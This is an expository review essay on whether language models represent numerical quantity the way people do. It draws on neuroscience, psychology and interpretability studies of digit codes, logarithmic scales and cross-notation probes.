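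Parietal recordings come from monkeys. Diester and Nieder spent months teaching two monkeys to match the digits 1 to 4 with the same numbers of dots. According to Cohen Kadosh and Walsh, many prefrontal neurons represented a number in both formats, but hardly any parietal neurons did. They suggest that the prefrontal neurons reflected how the monkeys planned to respond, not the number itself. Dehaene objects that the monkeys would then have needed a separate strategy for every number. On either reading, some neurons responded alike to the digit and the dots, at least after extensive training.

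### Braille readers

Rączy and colleagues compared two symbolic notations, Braille numbers read by touch and digits read by sight, in 23 sighted women who had learned tactile Braille. Participants felt a Braille number for 300 milliseconds, then saw a digit and pressed the button for the digit's value. They took 1,081 milliseconds when the two numbers matched and 1,117 when they differed. The left intraparietal sulcus was also less active after a match, as expected if touch and sight lead to overlapping representations.

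To see whether the overlap involved quantity, the team checked whether brain activity rose with the difference between the two numbers. It did for Braille, though the evidence was modest (p = 0.039). For printed number words followed by digits, the trend was similar but not statistically significant (p = 0.092). The two trends did not differ reliably, so the experiment doesn't show that Braille evokes quantity more readily than printed words do.

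The same women had earlier named the digits aloud instead of pressing buttons. Matching Braille numbers again helped, but when the numbers did not match, how close they were in value made no visible difference. Rączy and colleagues concluded that in this task the women had linked the two notations through the sound of the number's name. The women therefore seem to have linked the same symbols through sound in one task and partly through quantity in another. Rączy and colleagues leave open whether the code they found in the brain scans is abstract.

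### How much a shared region proves

Studies of whole brain regions support the triple-code model more clearly than the decoders do. Faye, Jacquin-Courtois and colleagues (2019), in *Numerical cognition*, pooled 28 imaging studies and found that symbols and dots both activated the intraparietal sulcus on both sides of the brain. No region responded more reliably to symbols than to dots. But symbols and dots can activate the same region through different neurons, just as Riemenschneider and Frank's two invented languages used the same part of a model's hidden states without sharing individual numbers.

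Activity in this region also does not always indicate number. Cappelletti, Muggleton and Walsh (2009), in *Quantity without numbers and numbers without quantity in the parietal cortex*, found that disrupting it with magnetic pulses impaired people's decisions about which of two numbers was larger, but also about whether a bikini or a coat was larger and whether "12.07" was a summer date. The last task involves the meaning of a number but no comparison of quantities.

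The brain may not code even all sets of dots in the same way. *Spatial Arrangement and Set Size Influence the Coding of Non-symbolic Quantities* reports that the region's response to larger sets depended on how the dots were arranged. It was strongest for random patterns, and it barely rose with the number of dots for patterns like those on dice. People may recognize a dice pattern as a familiar shape, in which case it works more like a symbol than a set whose size they have to estimate.

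Brain damage can show whether a region is necessary as well as active. Duricy, Durisko and Fiez (2025), in *The role of the intraparietal sulcus in numeracy*, collected 27 published cases of damage to the left parietal lobe. Only 4 of the 25 patients who had taken tests of approximation did poorly, and all four were among the eight with clear damage to the intraparietal sulcus. The link held for comparisons of both symbols and dots. Eleven of 22 patients had trouble converting numbers between notations, but this was not linked to damage to the intraparietal sulcus. These results support a magnitude code that serves both formats, with a separate route for conversion. But four patients are very few, and the others with damage to the region did not show this impairment in approximation, perhaps because the right hemisphere compensated.

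A larger study by the same team gave weaker support. In *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* (2025), 104 people with left-hemisphere strokes judged which of two groups of dots was larger, did written sums and wrote numbers. Poor performance with dots tended to accompany damage in and around the intraparietal sulcus, but this association was not statistically significant after correction for testing the whole brain. Poor performance with exact numbers was linked to damage across a large area of the frontal and temporal lobes, but that link disappeared after controlling for language impairment.

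This suggests that people depend on language more for exact numbers than for rough comparisons. It is weaker evidence about format, because the rough task used only dots and the exact tasks used only symbols. A fairer test would include rough comparisons of digits.

### Word statistics and human number effects

The distance and size effects are the usual evidence that people convert number symbols into magnitudes. Over the past decade, several researchers have argued that, for symbols, these effects come from how often people encounter each symbol and what they associate with it.

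The size effect, in which people compare small numbers faster than large ones, has the simplest alternative explanation. People see small numbers more often, and they generally recognize frequent symbols faster. In *The Source of the Symbolic Numerical Distance and Size Effects* (2016), Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova tested this by teaching people new symbols for the digits and controlling how often each one appeared. The size effect depended mainly on the frequency of the symbols, not on the ratio between their values. Eger suggested to Live Science that frequency might also explain why small numbers had clearer patterns of brain activity in the decoding study.

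The distance effect could come from associations between digits and the words "small" and "large". Suppose a person learns only how often each digit is the larger of a pair. If the digits 1 to 9 are equally common, the association with "large" is 1 for 9, because it is larger than all eight other digits. It is 7/8 for 8 and 0 for 1. The person could then find it easier to compare 9 with 1 than 9 with 8 because the associations differ more, without representing any quantity.

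In ordinary use, numbers' associations and values vary together. In *Symbolic Numerical Distance Effect Does Not Reflect the Difference between Numbers*, Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2017) separated them by teaching new symbols only for 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9. Under the same simple assumption, each symbol's association with "large" is the share of the other five symbols that have smaller values.

| Pair | Difference in value | Difference in association, all nine digits | Difference in association, six symbols |
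|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.2 |
| 3 and 7 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 and 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

A magnitude code predicts that people comparing newly learned number symbols will find 3 and 7 much easier to compare than 2 and 3. If the distance effect comes from association, the two comparisons should be about equally hard, because the new set has no symbols between 3 and 7. The results fitted association, with the gap between 3 and 7 counting as one step instead of four. The participants knew what values the symbols stood for, so the distance effect can be independent of quantity even when people know the quantities. However, newly learned symbols may behave differently from digits that people have used since childhood.

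Cohen Kadosh and Walsh cite a related finding that people who become expert with artificial digits show the usual number effects even if nobody has connected the symbols to quantities. They accept that word frequency might affect the distance effect, but point to experiments that limited such influences and still found the effect.

Digit shape is another possible cause. In a commentary on Cohen Kadosh and Walsh's article, the psychologist Dale Cohen describes an experiment in which people judged whether two numerals were the same. Their speed depended on how similar the numerals looked, not on how close the values were. Similarity in shape and closeness in value are easy to confuse because they correlate at 0.62. Cohen Kadosh and Walsh reply that shape may have been more noticeable than value in this task.

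Hutchinson and Louwerse extended the argument to space in *Language statistics explain the spatial–numerical association of response codes* (2014). They attribute the SNARC effect to how people use number words, an explanation that doesn't require a mental number line. In *The use of number words in natural language obeys Weber's law* (2020), Rinaldi and Marelli compared the contexts in which people use number words and found a pattern like the ratio effect. Words for numbers that were further apart, or in a larger ratio, appeared in less similar contexts.

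People might learn a compressed number scale from language, or they might already have one that shapes what they write, for example by leading them to use "ninety" and "ninety-one" more interchangeably than "one" and "two". A language model would learn the same pattern in either case, so distance and size effects in its number features cannot show whether it has a magnitude code or has only learned how people use the symbols.

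Language statistics explain much less about how infants and animals perceive sets. Faye and colleagues mention guppies that judge small quantities quickly and honeybees that can count flower petals up to three. These abilities must have some other source, even if many effects found with number symbols come from language.

### Dots or symbols as the standard

For a model trained only on text, the fairest human comparison is the link between digits and number words. A number word that people don't consciously see can affect their response to a digit, but notation still influences memory and automatic judgements. Representing "5" and "five" with partly different features therefore doesn't make a model less humanlike. Even if a model linked digits and number words as people do, that would be little evidence that it represents quantity.

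A claim that a model has something like the analog magnitude code should meet a harder standard, which is evidence that the model links number symbols to sets. Piazza and Eger discuss the hypothesis that people understand number symbols by connecting their shapes to an existing sense of how many things are in a set. Training studies give this hypothesis some support. *Neuronal foundations of human numerical representations* (Eger, 2016) cites work in which practice at adding and subtracting groups of dots improved people's performance with symbols.

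The human number code is only partly independent of format, so it would be unfair to require a model to represent five dots and the digit 5 identically. The one-way transfer that Eger and colleagues found in people is a more reasonable target. A model that accepts images would match it if a probe trained on digits could estimate the number of dots in a picture better than chance, with larger errors for larger sets.

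## Whether the features encode quantity or only labels, digits and order

Whether a model represents quantity depends on how its features relate different numbers to one another and whether it uses those features to judge amounts.

### Four kinds of information

A feature that responds to 2 in several notations could encode the number's identity, its position in a sequence, its last digit or its magnitude. An identity code would mark "2" and "two" as names for the same thing without indicating how 2 relates to 3. A position code would mark both names as second in the sequence. A magnitude code would represent an amount twice as large as one and half as large as four.

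All four codes treat "2" and "two" alike, so those two tokens can't show which code a model has. Other tokens can.

| Code | "two" compared with "2" | "February" compared with "2" | "32" compared with "2" | "3" compared with "2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Same | Different | Different | Different |
| Position | Same | Same | Thirty places later | Next in line |
| Last digit | Same | Same | Same | Different |
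| Magnitude | Same | Not an amount | 16 times as large | 1.5 times as large |

The mod-10 features that Gould and colleagues found with sparse autoencoders match the row for the last digit. The feature for 2 is present in "2", "32", "172" and "February", and by the team's definition also in "two", but not in "3". An analog magnitude code would not group numbers this way. On a logarithmic number line, 2 and 3 are about 0.6 doublings apart and 2 and 32 are four doublings apart, so people should find 2 and 32 much easier to tell apart than 2 and 3.

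This feature also shows that responding to many notations is not evidence that a feature encodes quantity. It responds to months and ordinals, which a pure quantity feature should not do, since February, for example, is not an amount.

The successor heads that use these features are also biased toward larger numbers, but features that encoded only order would be enough to produce this bias. Position and magnitude are the hardest pair to separate, because the tenth number in the count list is also ten. They can be separated using sequences without amounts, such as the alphabet, and amounts that have no place of their own in the count list, such as "three dozen".

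### A separate code for each digit

The strongest case against a magnitude code started from the mistakes models make. If a model added by combining amounts, a little noise would give an answer close to the right one. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, it might give 831 or 834. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that Llama 3 8B was more likely to give answers such as 633 or 823. When it added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 percent of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit. GPT-4o made the same kind of error when it added fifteen numbers.

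Llama's errors in comparing numbers showed a similar pattern. Levy and Geva took all pairs of numbers below 1,000 that differ in only one digit and asked the model which number was larger. If the model encoded magnitude, it should have trouble with pairs like 121 and 122 and almost none with pairs like 121 and 821. It was wrong for 6 percent of the pairs that differed in the units, 3 percent in the tens and 8 percent in the hundreds. The error rate was highest for the pairs that were furthest apart, which is the opposite of a distance effect.

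Levy and Geva then looked for the digits in the hidden states. They trained a probe for each digit that maps the hidden state onto a circle, with digit t at

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)).

The ten digits are spaced 36 degrees apart around this circle, with 9 next to 0. The probes recovered every digit of an unfamiliar number 91 percent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 percent in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. In most other number bases, accuracy stayed below 20 percent. Llama's result is more surprising because its vocabulary has a single token for each number up to 999, so its input doesn't separate the 7 in "375" from the 3 and the 5.

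The model also appears to use these codes. Moving a digit to the opposite side of its circle should change it by 5, so that 375 becomes 325. Levy and Geva made this edit while Llama completed prompts such as "375 + 0 =". Llama gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 percent of cases and a close number, such as one with the new digit off by one, in about half. Editing a direction for the number's overall value produced the intended number less than 1 percent of the time.

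The result most relevant to cross-format features is in an appendix, where they applied the probes, trained only on digits, to the number words from "zero" to "fifty". In the best layer, the probes correctly identified 68.6 percent of the words. The model's representations of "22" and "twenty-two" therefore share at least an encoding of their two digits.

Levy and Geva also tried to read the whole value from a single circle with 2,000 positions, and succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence against magnitude than it looks, because the positions are only 0.18 degrees apart and an error of one degree shifts the answer by more than five. A single digit can still be read correctly with any error below 18 degrees. A representation of size accurate to within 10 or 20 percent would fail the 2,000-position test almost completely, as would a person's analog magnitude code.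 Levy and Geva accept that other representations of number may exist alongside the digits. They also suggest that storing digits separately protects against noise, since one percent of noise can turn 120 into 121 but isn't enough to change a separately stored digit.

Later work contradicts the claim that whole values are not recoverable. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) used a probe built from waves that repeat at different intervals along the number line, and recovered exact values almost perfectly from the embeddings of most models. One large model, OLMo 2 32B, was an exception. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* applied the same kind of probe to hidden states, and no other kind was systematically better in any of six models.

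Reading a number exactly is still different from finding its magnitude. Suppose a model represents numbers up to 1,000 with one wave of period 10 and another of period 1,000. The short wave gives the last digit, while the long one changes slowly and so gives only a rough idea of size. For example, 372 and 872 are identical on the short wave but far apart on the long one, where 372 and 378 are almost the same. A model with both waves would have a last-digit code and something like a magnitude code. Claude, Anthropic's language model, seems to combine these two kinds of information when it adds. The remaining questions are how much of the representation is about size and what the model does with that information.

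### Numbers as strings of characters

A digit string can represent a quantity or just a sequence of symbols, as 911 does when someone in the US dials it in an emergency. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) tested whether models distinguish the two uses. They asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, to rate the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1.

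They compared the answers with two measures of difference. One counts how many digits a person would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other, which is called the edit distance. The other depends on size. Apart from a tiny correction that allows for zero, it is

difference = 1 − (smaller number / larger number).

199 is much closer in size to 200 than to 299, with differences of 0.005 and 0.33 as fractions of the larger number. But it is closer to 299 in edit distance, because turning 199 into 299 takes one digit change and turning it into 200 takes three.

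The models' answers reflected both measures. The table gives the share of variation in the similarity ratings that each measure explains, averaged over the six models. The team marked the numbers as integers or strings in two versions of the prompt, as a programmer would.

| Prompt | Size alone | Edit distance alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No type given | 61% | 21% | 73% |
| Marked as integers | 65% | 16% | 72% |
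| Marked as strings | 41% | 31% | 62% |

Numerical size matters more than spelling, even when the prompt asks about strings. The string-like answers to the plain prompt aren't mistakes, because that prompt doesn't specify the kind of similarity. Edit distance still added about eight percentage points when the prompt marked the numbers as integers, which is more telling.

Unfamiliar notation made the models rely more on spelling. For numbers in base 10, size alone explained 78 percent of the variation in Llama 3.1 70B's ratings, and edit distance, a measure of spelling difference, explained 11 percent. For numbers in base 4, size explained 34 percent and edit distance 37 percent. If the model had converted both notations into one magnitude code, its ratings should have followed size equally well in both. The model may simply read base 4 poorly, but that would still mean its size judgments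 depend on familiar notation.

Marjieh and colleagues found the same mixture inside Llama 3.1 8B. They trained one probe to predict the difference in size between the two numbers in the prompt. Its output correlated at 0.92 with the true difference and at 0.39 with edit distance. Some of the correlation with edit distance is unavoidable, because numbers of similar size often begin with the same digits.

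The mixture can also lead to wrong decisions. The team asked the models to choose between two test tubes of a compound, one with a concentration of 685 parts per million and one with 791, when the target was 785. The right choice is 791, but 685 shares more digits with 785. Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tube 37 percent of the time, and GPT-4o did so 0.02 percent of the time. With five-digit concentrations, the rates rose to 47 and 0.4 percent. All these models date from 2024, and the gap between the weakest and the strongest suggests that better models learn to disregard how numbers are written when the task is clearly about amounts.

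### Jumps at 10 and 100

The number of digits leaves a mark of its own. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* examined six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters for a sudden jump between 9 and 10 and between 99 and 100. Psychologists call such a jump categorical perception when people hear or see a sharp boundary in something that varies smoothly, as they do with some speech sounds. The study compared a smooth logarithmic scale with one that adds a fixed amount whenever two numbers differ in length:

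distance = |log m − log n| + 1 if m and n have different numbers of digits.

In all six models, the version with the jump fitted better at every layer the study treated as primary, but not in the early and late layers. Around 10, the jump explained 5 to 27 percent of the variation in distance that the logarithmic scale left out, depending on the model. Between 70 and 130, the smooth scale fitted poorly, with a correlation of at most 0.14 to 0.44, while the version with the jump reached 0.32 to 0.68. In the version with the jump, the step from 99 to 100 covers more distance than all the steps from 70 to 99 combined. The models showed no comparable jump at 15 or 150, or between temperatures that people would call cold and hot.

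A poor fit over the range 70 to 130 doesn't rule out a magnitude code. The largest number in this range is less than twice the smallest, so differences in size are small and other influences can easily hide them. The jump at 100 does show that notation affects the representation, because the quantity increases by only one there, as it does at every other step. In Roman numerals, the same step shortens the numeral from XCIX to C.

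People also respond to place value. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* cites a 1981 experiment in which the time people took to compare two-digit numbers changed abruptly when the tens digit changed. People are also known to compare 42 with 57 faster than 47 with 62. Both pairs are 15 apart, but only in the first does the larger number also have the larger units digit. People evidently process tens and units separately to some extent, though Dehaene's comparisons with 65 suggest that they also judge the whole quantity. The triple-code model allows for this, since it includes both a digit code and a magnitude code. Digit codes in a language model are therefore compatible with humanlike number meaning, provided that the model also has a magnitude code.

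### Distance, size and ratio effects

The early evidence for a magnitude code came from small models. In *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023) looked for the three classic human effects in six models of the BERT and GPT-2 generation, each with 110 to 140 million parameters. They used the numbers 1 to 9 as digits, lowercase words and capitalized words.

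A model takes equally long to process any pair of numbers, so its processing time can't be compared with human reaction times. Shah and colleagues instead compared the model's hidden states for the two numbers, assuming that the more similar the states are, the longer a person would take to tell the numbers apart. They then measured how closely the similarities fit human reaction-time curves, with 1 indicating a perfect fit.

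| Effect | Fit for digits | Fit for number words |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.97 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Size | 0.84 | 0.52–0.60 |
| Ratio | 0.81 | 0.78–0.79 |

The distance and ratio effects appeared in every notation, but the size effect was strong only for digits. These fits are less impressive than they look because the team measured the distance effect after averaging all pairs with the same distance, which reduced 36 pairs to eight points and removed most of the scatter. The team also rescaled each model's similarities to run from 0 to 1, so a tiny difference in similarity would look the same as a large one.

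The assumption about reaction time is a bigger problem. The models didn't compare any numbers in this experiment, so the results show how the hidden states are arranged but leave open whether a model would have difficulty comparing 8 and 9. Co-occurrence would also produce similar hidden states, since Rinaldi and Marelli found that words for nearby numbers appear in similar contexts. Hu and colleagues later used the same stand-in for reaction time with newer models, so the same reservation applies to their results.

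When Shah and colleagues arranged the nine numbers along a single line, the correlation with a logarithmic number line was only 0.56 on average. The digits 2 and 9 were the furthest out of place. The team points out that 9 has a special role in bargain prices, which is unrelated to its size. They also tested each notation separately, comparing "5" with "8" and "five" with "eight" but never "5" with "eight", so each notation could have its own scale. The team does not suggest that the models process numbers as people do.

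Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, avoided the assumption about similarity by having GPT-3 compare numbers. They measured its confidence as the probability of the right answer divided by the total probability of "yes" and "no". Direct questions about numbers were too easy, so they set x and y equal to the two numbers and asked whether x was less than y.

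When GPT-3 compared numbers, its confidence grew with the distance between them, both for "one" to "nine" and for hundreds. The same happened when it compared the sizes of animals, such as an ant and a whale. But distance had no effect for letters of the alphabet, and GPT-3 was more confident about neighbouring months than distant ones.

A code for position alone should give similar results for letters, months and numbers, so the difference is some evidence that GPT-3 used more than order when it compared numbers, though not necessarily magnitude. Neighbouring months often appear side by side in text, so the model may have learned directly that February follows January. GPT-3 could have compared an ant with a whale by associating "ant" with "small" and "whale" with "large", as Krajcsi and Kojouharova propose people do when they compare number symbols.

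### A logarithmic scale in the hidden states

The most thorough search for a magnitude code is *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, in which Cacioli used methods from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive amounts such as brightness and weight. Cacioli mainly tested versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions, and later added Qwen 2.5 7B as a check.

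Cacioli put 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 into five sentences such as "The number 30 is a quantity", averaged each number's hidden states over the sentences, and measured the distance between every pair. On an evenly spaced scale, the gap between 100 and 1,000 would be ten times as wide as the gap between 10 and 100. On a logarithmic scale,

distance = a + b × |log m − log n|,

the two gaps are equal. In both main models, the logarithmic scale fitted better at all 16 layers in the upper half of the network, which Cacioli had chosen in advance as the primary layers. In Llama's best layers it explained 83 to 88 percent of the variation in distance, compared with 14 to 32 percent for the even scale. Qwen showed the same preference with a looser fit. So did Llama before its instruction training, which means that the scale comes from learning to predict text.

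Cacioli also tested simpler explanations, including the number of digits and word frequency. Magnitude on a logarithmic scale accounted for 55 to 63 percent of the variation by itself, and the number of digits for 8 to 15 percent. Nouns chosen to be as common as the numbers showed no such scale, so word frequency alone does not produce it.

A model could have both a rough scale of number size and the digit codes Levy and Geva describe, despite the apparent conflict between these results and theirs, because the two studies were suited to finding different things. Controlling for how many digits a number has does not control for which digits they are. Sixteen of Cacioli's 26 numbers end in zero, including all but one of those above 10, so a last-digit feature would be very hard to detect in this set. Levy and Geva tested whether a probe could recover a value exactly, so they could easily have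 missed a rough scale.

Cacioli measured the scale only with digits, which is the main limitation for the question of cross-format features. The original plan included a test with number words such as "forty-seven", but Cacioli did not run it. The results for time and distance were also logarithmic, but the hidden states for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" were less alike than those for two different durations in the same unit. A number may similarly not keep its place on the scale when it changes from digits to words. The probe in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* recovered size on a logarithmic scale across decimals and scientific notation, almost perfectly in simple prompts and less precisely in research papers, but both notations use digits.

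### More compression than the text predicts

Cacioli attributes the logarithmic scale to efficient coding. Among six million whole numbers from web pages, the frequency of a number n fell roughly as 1/n^0.773, which Cacioli considers close enough to 1/n to produce a nearly logarithmic scale.

The simplest efficient-coding formula makes a more exact prediction, which the paper does not compare with its results. If the slope of the internal scale is proportional to frequency, then

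f′(n) ∝ n^(−0.773), so f(n) ∝ n^(1 − 0.773) ≈ n^0.23.

An exponent of 1 means even spacing, and an exponent near 0 means a logarithmic scale. The models' measured exponent was about 0.01. At that value, the gap between 100 and 1,000 is only 5 percent wider than the gap between 1 and 10, whereas an exponent of 0.23 would make it about 2.8 times as wide.

| Exponent | Source | Gap from 100 to 1,000, relative to the gap from 1 to 10 |
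|---|---|---|
| 1 | Even spacing | 100 |
| 0.23 | Simplest efficient-coding formula | 2.8 |
| 0.01 | Cacioli's measurements | 1.05 |
| 0 | Exactly logarithmic | 1 |

The frequencies of numbers in text predict the direction of the compression but not its strength. Cacioli suggests that the models compress numbers so heavily because they have to fit them into the same space as everything else they represent. The fact that three different models have the same exponent is also slightly suspicious, since this could happen if the fitting procedure had a lower limit and reached it each time. More fundamentally, the study only observes that the frequencies and the scale occur together. Showing that the frequencies cause the scale would require training models on text with altered number frequencies.

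### Comparing "three dozen" with "twenty-eight"

Comparisons between digits are too easy to reveal a Weber fraction, since capable models almost never get them wrong. Cacioli therefore asked models which of two mixed expressions, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", was larger. The 1,500 pairs had ratios from 1.05 to 3.

| Model | Correct | Weber fraction | What predicted accuracy better |
|---|---|---|---|
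| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% | 0.20 | Ratio |
| Mistral 7B | 74.8% | 0.53 | Absolute difference |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.9% | 0.18 | Ratio |

Cacioli places Llama's and Qwen's values within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25 and Mistral's outside it. The first claim is uncertain because the error ranges extend beyond the human range, from 0.04 to 0.36 for Llama and from 0.04 to 1.53 for Qwen. The second is uncertain because human values reached 0.61 in the studies that Guillaume and Van Rinsveld pooled, a range that would include Mistral's value.

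Llama's accuracy also changes with ratio in a way that doesn't look human. By the bell-curve formula for dot comparisons, a person with a Weber fraction of 0.2 would be right about 57 percent of the time at a ratio of 1.05 and almost always at a ratio of 3. Llama did better than that on the hard pairs and worse on the easy ones, with 75 percent correct at the smallest ratio and 89 percent at the largest. A likely reason is that it often converted the expressions into exact numbers, which works equally well at any ratio, and sometimes misread an expression, which can also happen at any ratio. Llama's ratio effect is statistically reliable, but summarizing it with a single Weber fraction is misleading.

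Mistral scored exactly 50 percent in a control task with plain digits because it kept choosing the same option. The task's wording or layout is a more likely explanation than Cacioli's, which is that Mistral has the logarithmic scale but cannot use it to compare numbers. Both main models were nearly perfect on the digit comparisons in Cacioli's intervention experiment, and *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* reports at least 99.9 percent accuracy for the same Mistral model when it had to pick the larger number.

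For times and distances, Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing, despite having logarithmic scales for both. These questions mixed units, which the models may have failed to convert. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test with a single unit if this problem arose, but did not.

### Whether models use the scale

Cacioli tested whether the models use magnitude when they compare numbers, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Cacioli first used regression to find a direction in the models' hidden states that predicts the logarithm of a number. During the comparisons, Cacioli then shifted the hidden states along this direction and along ten random ones, and measured how much the probability of the answer changed.

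In layer 5 of Llama, where the logarithmic pattern is still fairly weak, a push along the magnitude direction moved the probability by 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as a random push. Larger pushes had larger effects. In layer 23, where the pattern is strongest, the push had only about 1.2 times the effect of a random one. The paper reports this effect as 0.1 percentage points in a table and 1.1 in the discussion. The second figure fits the ratio, since the discussion puts the random effect at 0.9, but the effect is small either way. Mistral showed a similar drop between an early and a later layer.

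Cacioli takes this to mean that the clearest number line in the model is not the one it uses for comparison. The evidence for that is thin. Each hidden state has 4,096 values and there were only 26 numbers, so the regression could have fitted any 26 labels perfectly, including random ones, and it did reach a perfect fit at every layer. Many directions would have passed this test equally well, and Cacioli tried only one. Cacioli did confirm that the main direction of variation among the 26 numbers was strongly correlated with their magnitude, which makes the chosen direction plausible but does not show that it is the only one.

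The weak effect in later layers could have other explanations. The model might use magnitude there in a way that an edit along a single direction can't disrupt. Or it might already have copied the relevant information to the last token of the prompt, where it produces the answer. Levy and Geva edited layer 3 to avoid this problem.

The same Llama model responded much more specifically to an edit based on the number of digits. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* used a direction that separates numbers below 10 from the rest. In layer 5, pushing along this direction changed the model's confidence in comparisons about 70 times as much as a random push did, and here too the effect shrank sharply in later layers. The figures of 70 and 4 are not directly comparable because the two experiments used different tasks and measures. A direction for the number of digits also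 necessarily carries some information about size, since every two-digit number is larger than every one-digit number.

Questions that contain no numerals provide better causal evidence. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues asked models questions such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi. They found a small set of directions that encode the birth years of the people named, and changing the hidden states along those directions changed the models' answers. A model that answers this way has retrieved a number from a name and compared it on an internal scale, without matching any digits in the prompt. But a birth year is a position in time, so the experiment can't separate magnitude from order. The same edits on questions about weights or populations would come closer to testing whether models compute with amounts.

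## Whether models can use a number across notations, rare scripts and pictures

A model could have one accurate scale of size for ordinary digits and another for scientific notation, with no connection between them. Training a probe on both notations together would probably not reveal this, because the probe can succeed with or without a common code in the model.

### What a joint probe misses

Suppose that a model represents a number of size m as m·u when it reads decimal notation and as m·v when it reads scientific notation, where u and v are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. The two codes have nothing in common. A linear probe multiplies the hidden state by a set of weights, and the weights u + v give

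(u + v) · (m u) = m(u · u) + m(v · u) = m + 0 = m,

(u + v) · (m v) = m(u · v) + m(v · v) = 0 + m = m.

The probe gives the right size for both notations, and training on a mixture of the two would produce weights like these. A probe trained only on decimals would learn u and return zero for every number in scientific notation. To detect a common code, researchers have to train the probe on one notation and test it on the other.

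Passing this test is good evidence of a common code, but failing it is weaker evidence against one. Suppose a model represents a number's magnitude m as m(s + u) in decimals and m(s + v) in scientific notation, where s, u and v are unit vectors at right angles to each other. A probe trained on decimals can read m from s, u or a mixture of the two. Standard training methods favor small weights, so the probe would learn (s + u)/2, which gives m/2 for scientific notation. It would put those numbers in the right order but halve the differences between them, even though the weights s would have worked perfectly in both notations.

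In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner tested whether probes could read the size of numbers in decimal and scientific notation from Mistral 7B. A probe trained on both notations explained more than 99.8 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the numbers' size. A probe trained only on decimal notation explained 56 percent of the variation for scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation explained 34 percent for decimals.

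The transfer scores are worse than they look, because the transferred probes either did not reliably recover even the number of digits or put the numbers on the wrong scale. The numbers had two to nine digits, with each length equally common. If they were spread evenly within each length, the number of digits alone would explain about 99 percent of the variation. In scientific notation, the exponent gives the number of digits, and the probe used the hidden state at the end of the numeral, where the exponent is. The joint probe must also have picked up the leading digits, because its typical error was only 2.3 percent.

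Yuchi and colleagues say the probes transferred poorly because data from one notation do not fully determine a probe's weights, as in the example with s. They also took each probe from the layer where it worked best on its own notation, and probes from another layer might transfer better. The results are compatible with a partly shared magnitude code but give little support to a single code for both notations. The evidence for a shared code is better for individual digits than for magnitude, because digit probes have transferred better. Gould and colleagues trained a last-digit probe only on numbers written in digits, and it still worked on number words and most Roman numerals. Levy and Geva's digit probes also transferred to number words.

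### Comparing numbers in mixed notation

A model with a single magnitude code should answer "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" about as accurately as the same question with both numbers in ordinary digits. Yuchi and colleagues found that models compared numbers in the same notation perfectly, but seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters got only 50 to 70 percent of mixed comparisons right, where guessing would give 50 percent. Yet a classifier trained on the hidden state at the end of the question could usually identify the larger number.

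| Model | Model's answers | Classifier | Answers after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with classifier objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
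| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 99.0% |

The gap between the first two columns exists partly because the classifier learned from 8,000 pairs with the right answers, while the model saw one worked example. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, which was the right answer in the example. When the team swapped the numbers in the example, Llama 2 switched to choosing the first. Its score of about 50 percent therefore results from copying the position of the example's answer and doesn't measure how well it can judge size.

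The classifier could also be doing the comparison itself. If the hidden state contains the sizes of both numbers, a linear classifier only has to subtract one from the other. But for pairs that were close in size, the classifiers for four models did much better than a probe that estimated the ratio of the two numbers. The team infers that those four models compare the numbers internally.

Fine-tuning on the task raised the models' average accuracy from 57 to 92 percent. Adding the classifier's success as a second training objective raised it to 95 percent, although Llama 3.1 did slightly worse. The added objective rewarded the comparison, not the representation of each number's size, so the gain is not clear evidence that a better magnitude code leads to better answers. The team also tried rewarding the representation of size and found no benefit, perhaps because the probes could already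 recover size almost perfectly. The team did not edit the hidden states while a model was answering, so it remains unclear whether the models use the magnitudes that the probes find.

Larger models did much better. GPT-4.1 was right 94 percent of the time. When the numbers were within about 7 percent of each other, though, it was right only 75 to 85 percent of the time, even with up to five worked examples. Like the smaller models, it had to answer without working through the problem. A model that first writes "5.7 × 10² = 570" only has to compare two numbers in digits, which even the small models do perfectly. Cacioli's comparisons of "three dozen" with "twenty-eight" allow the same kind of conversion. A newer model could therefore get every mixed comparison right by translating between symbols, so its success would not show that it has a common magnitude code.

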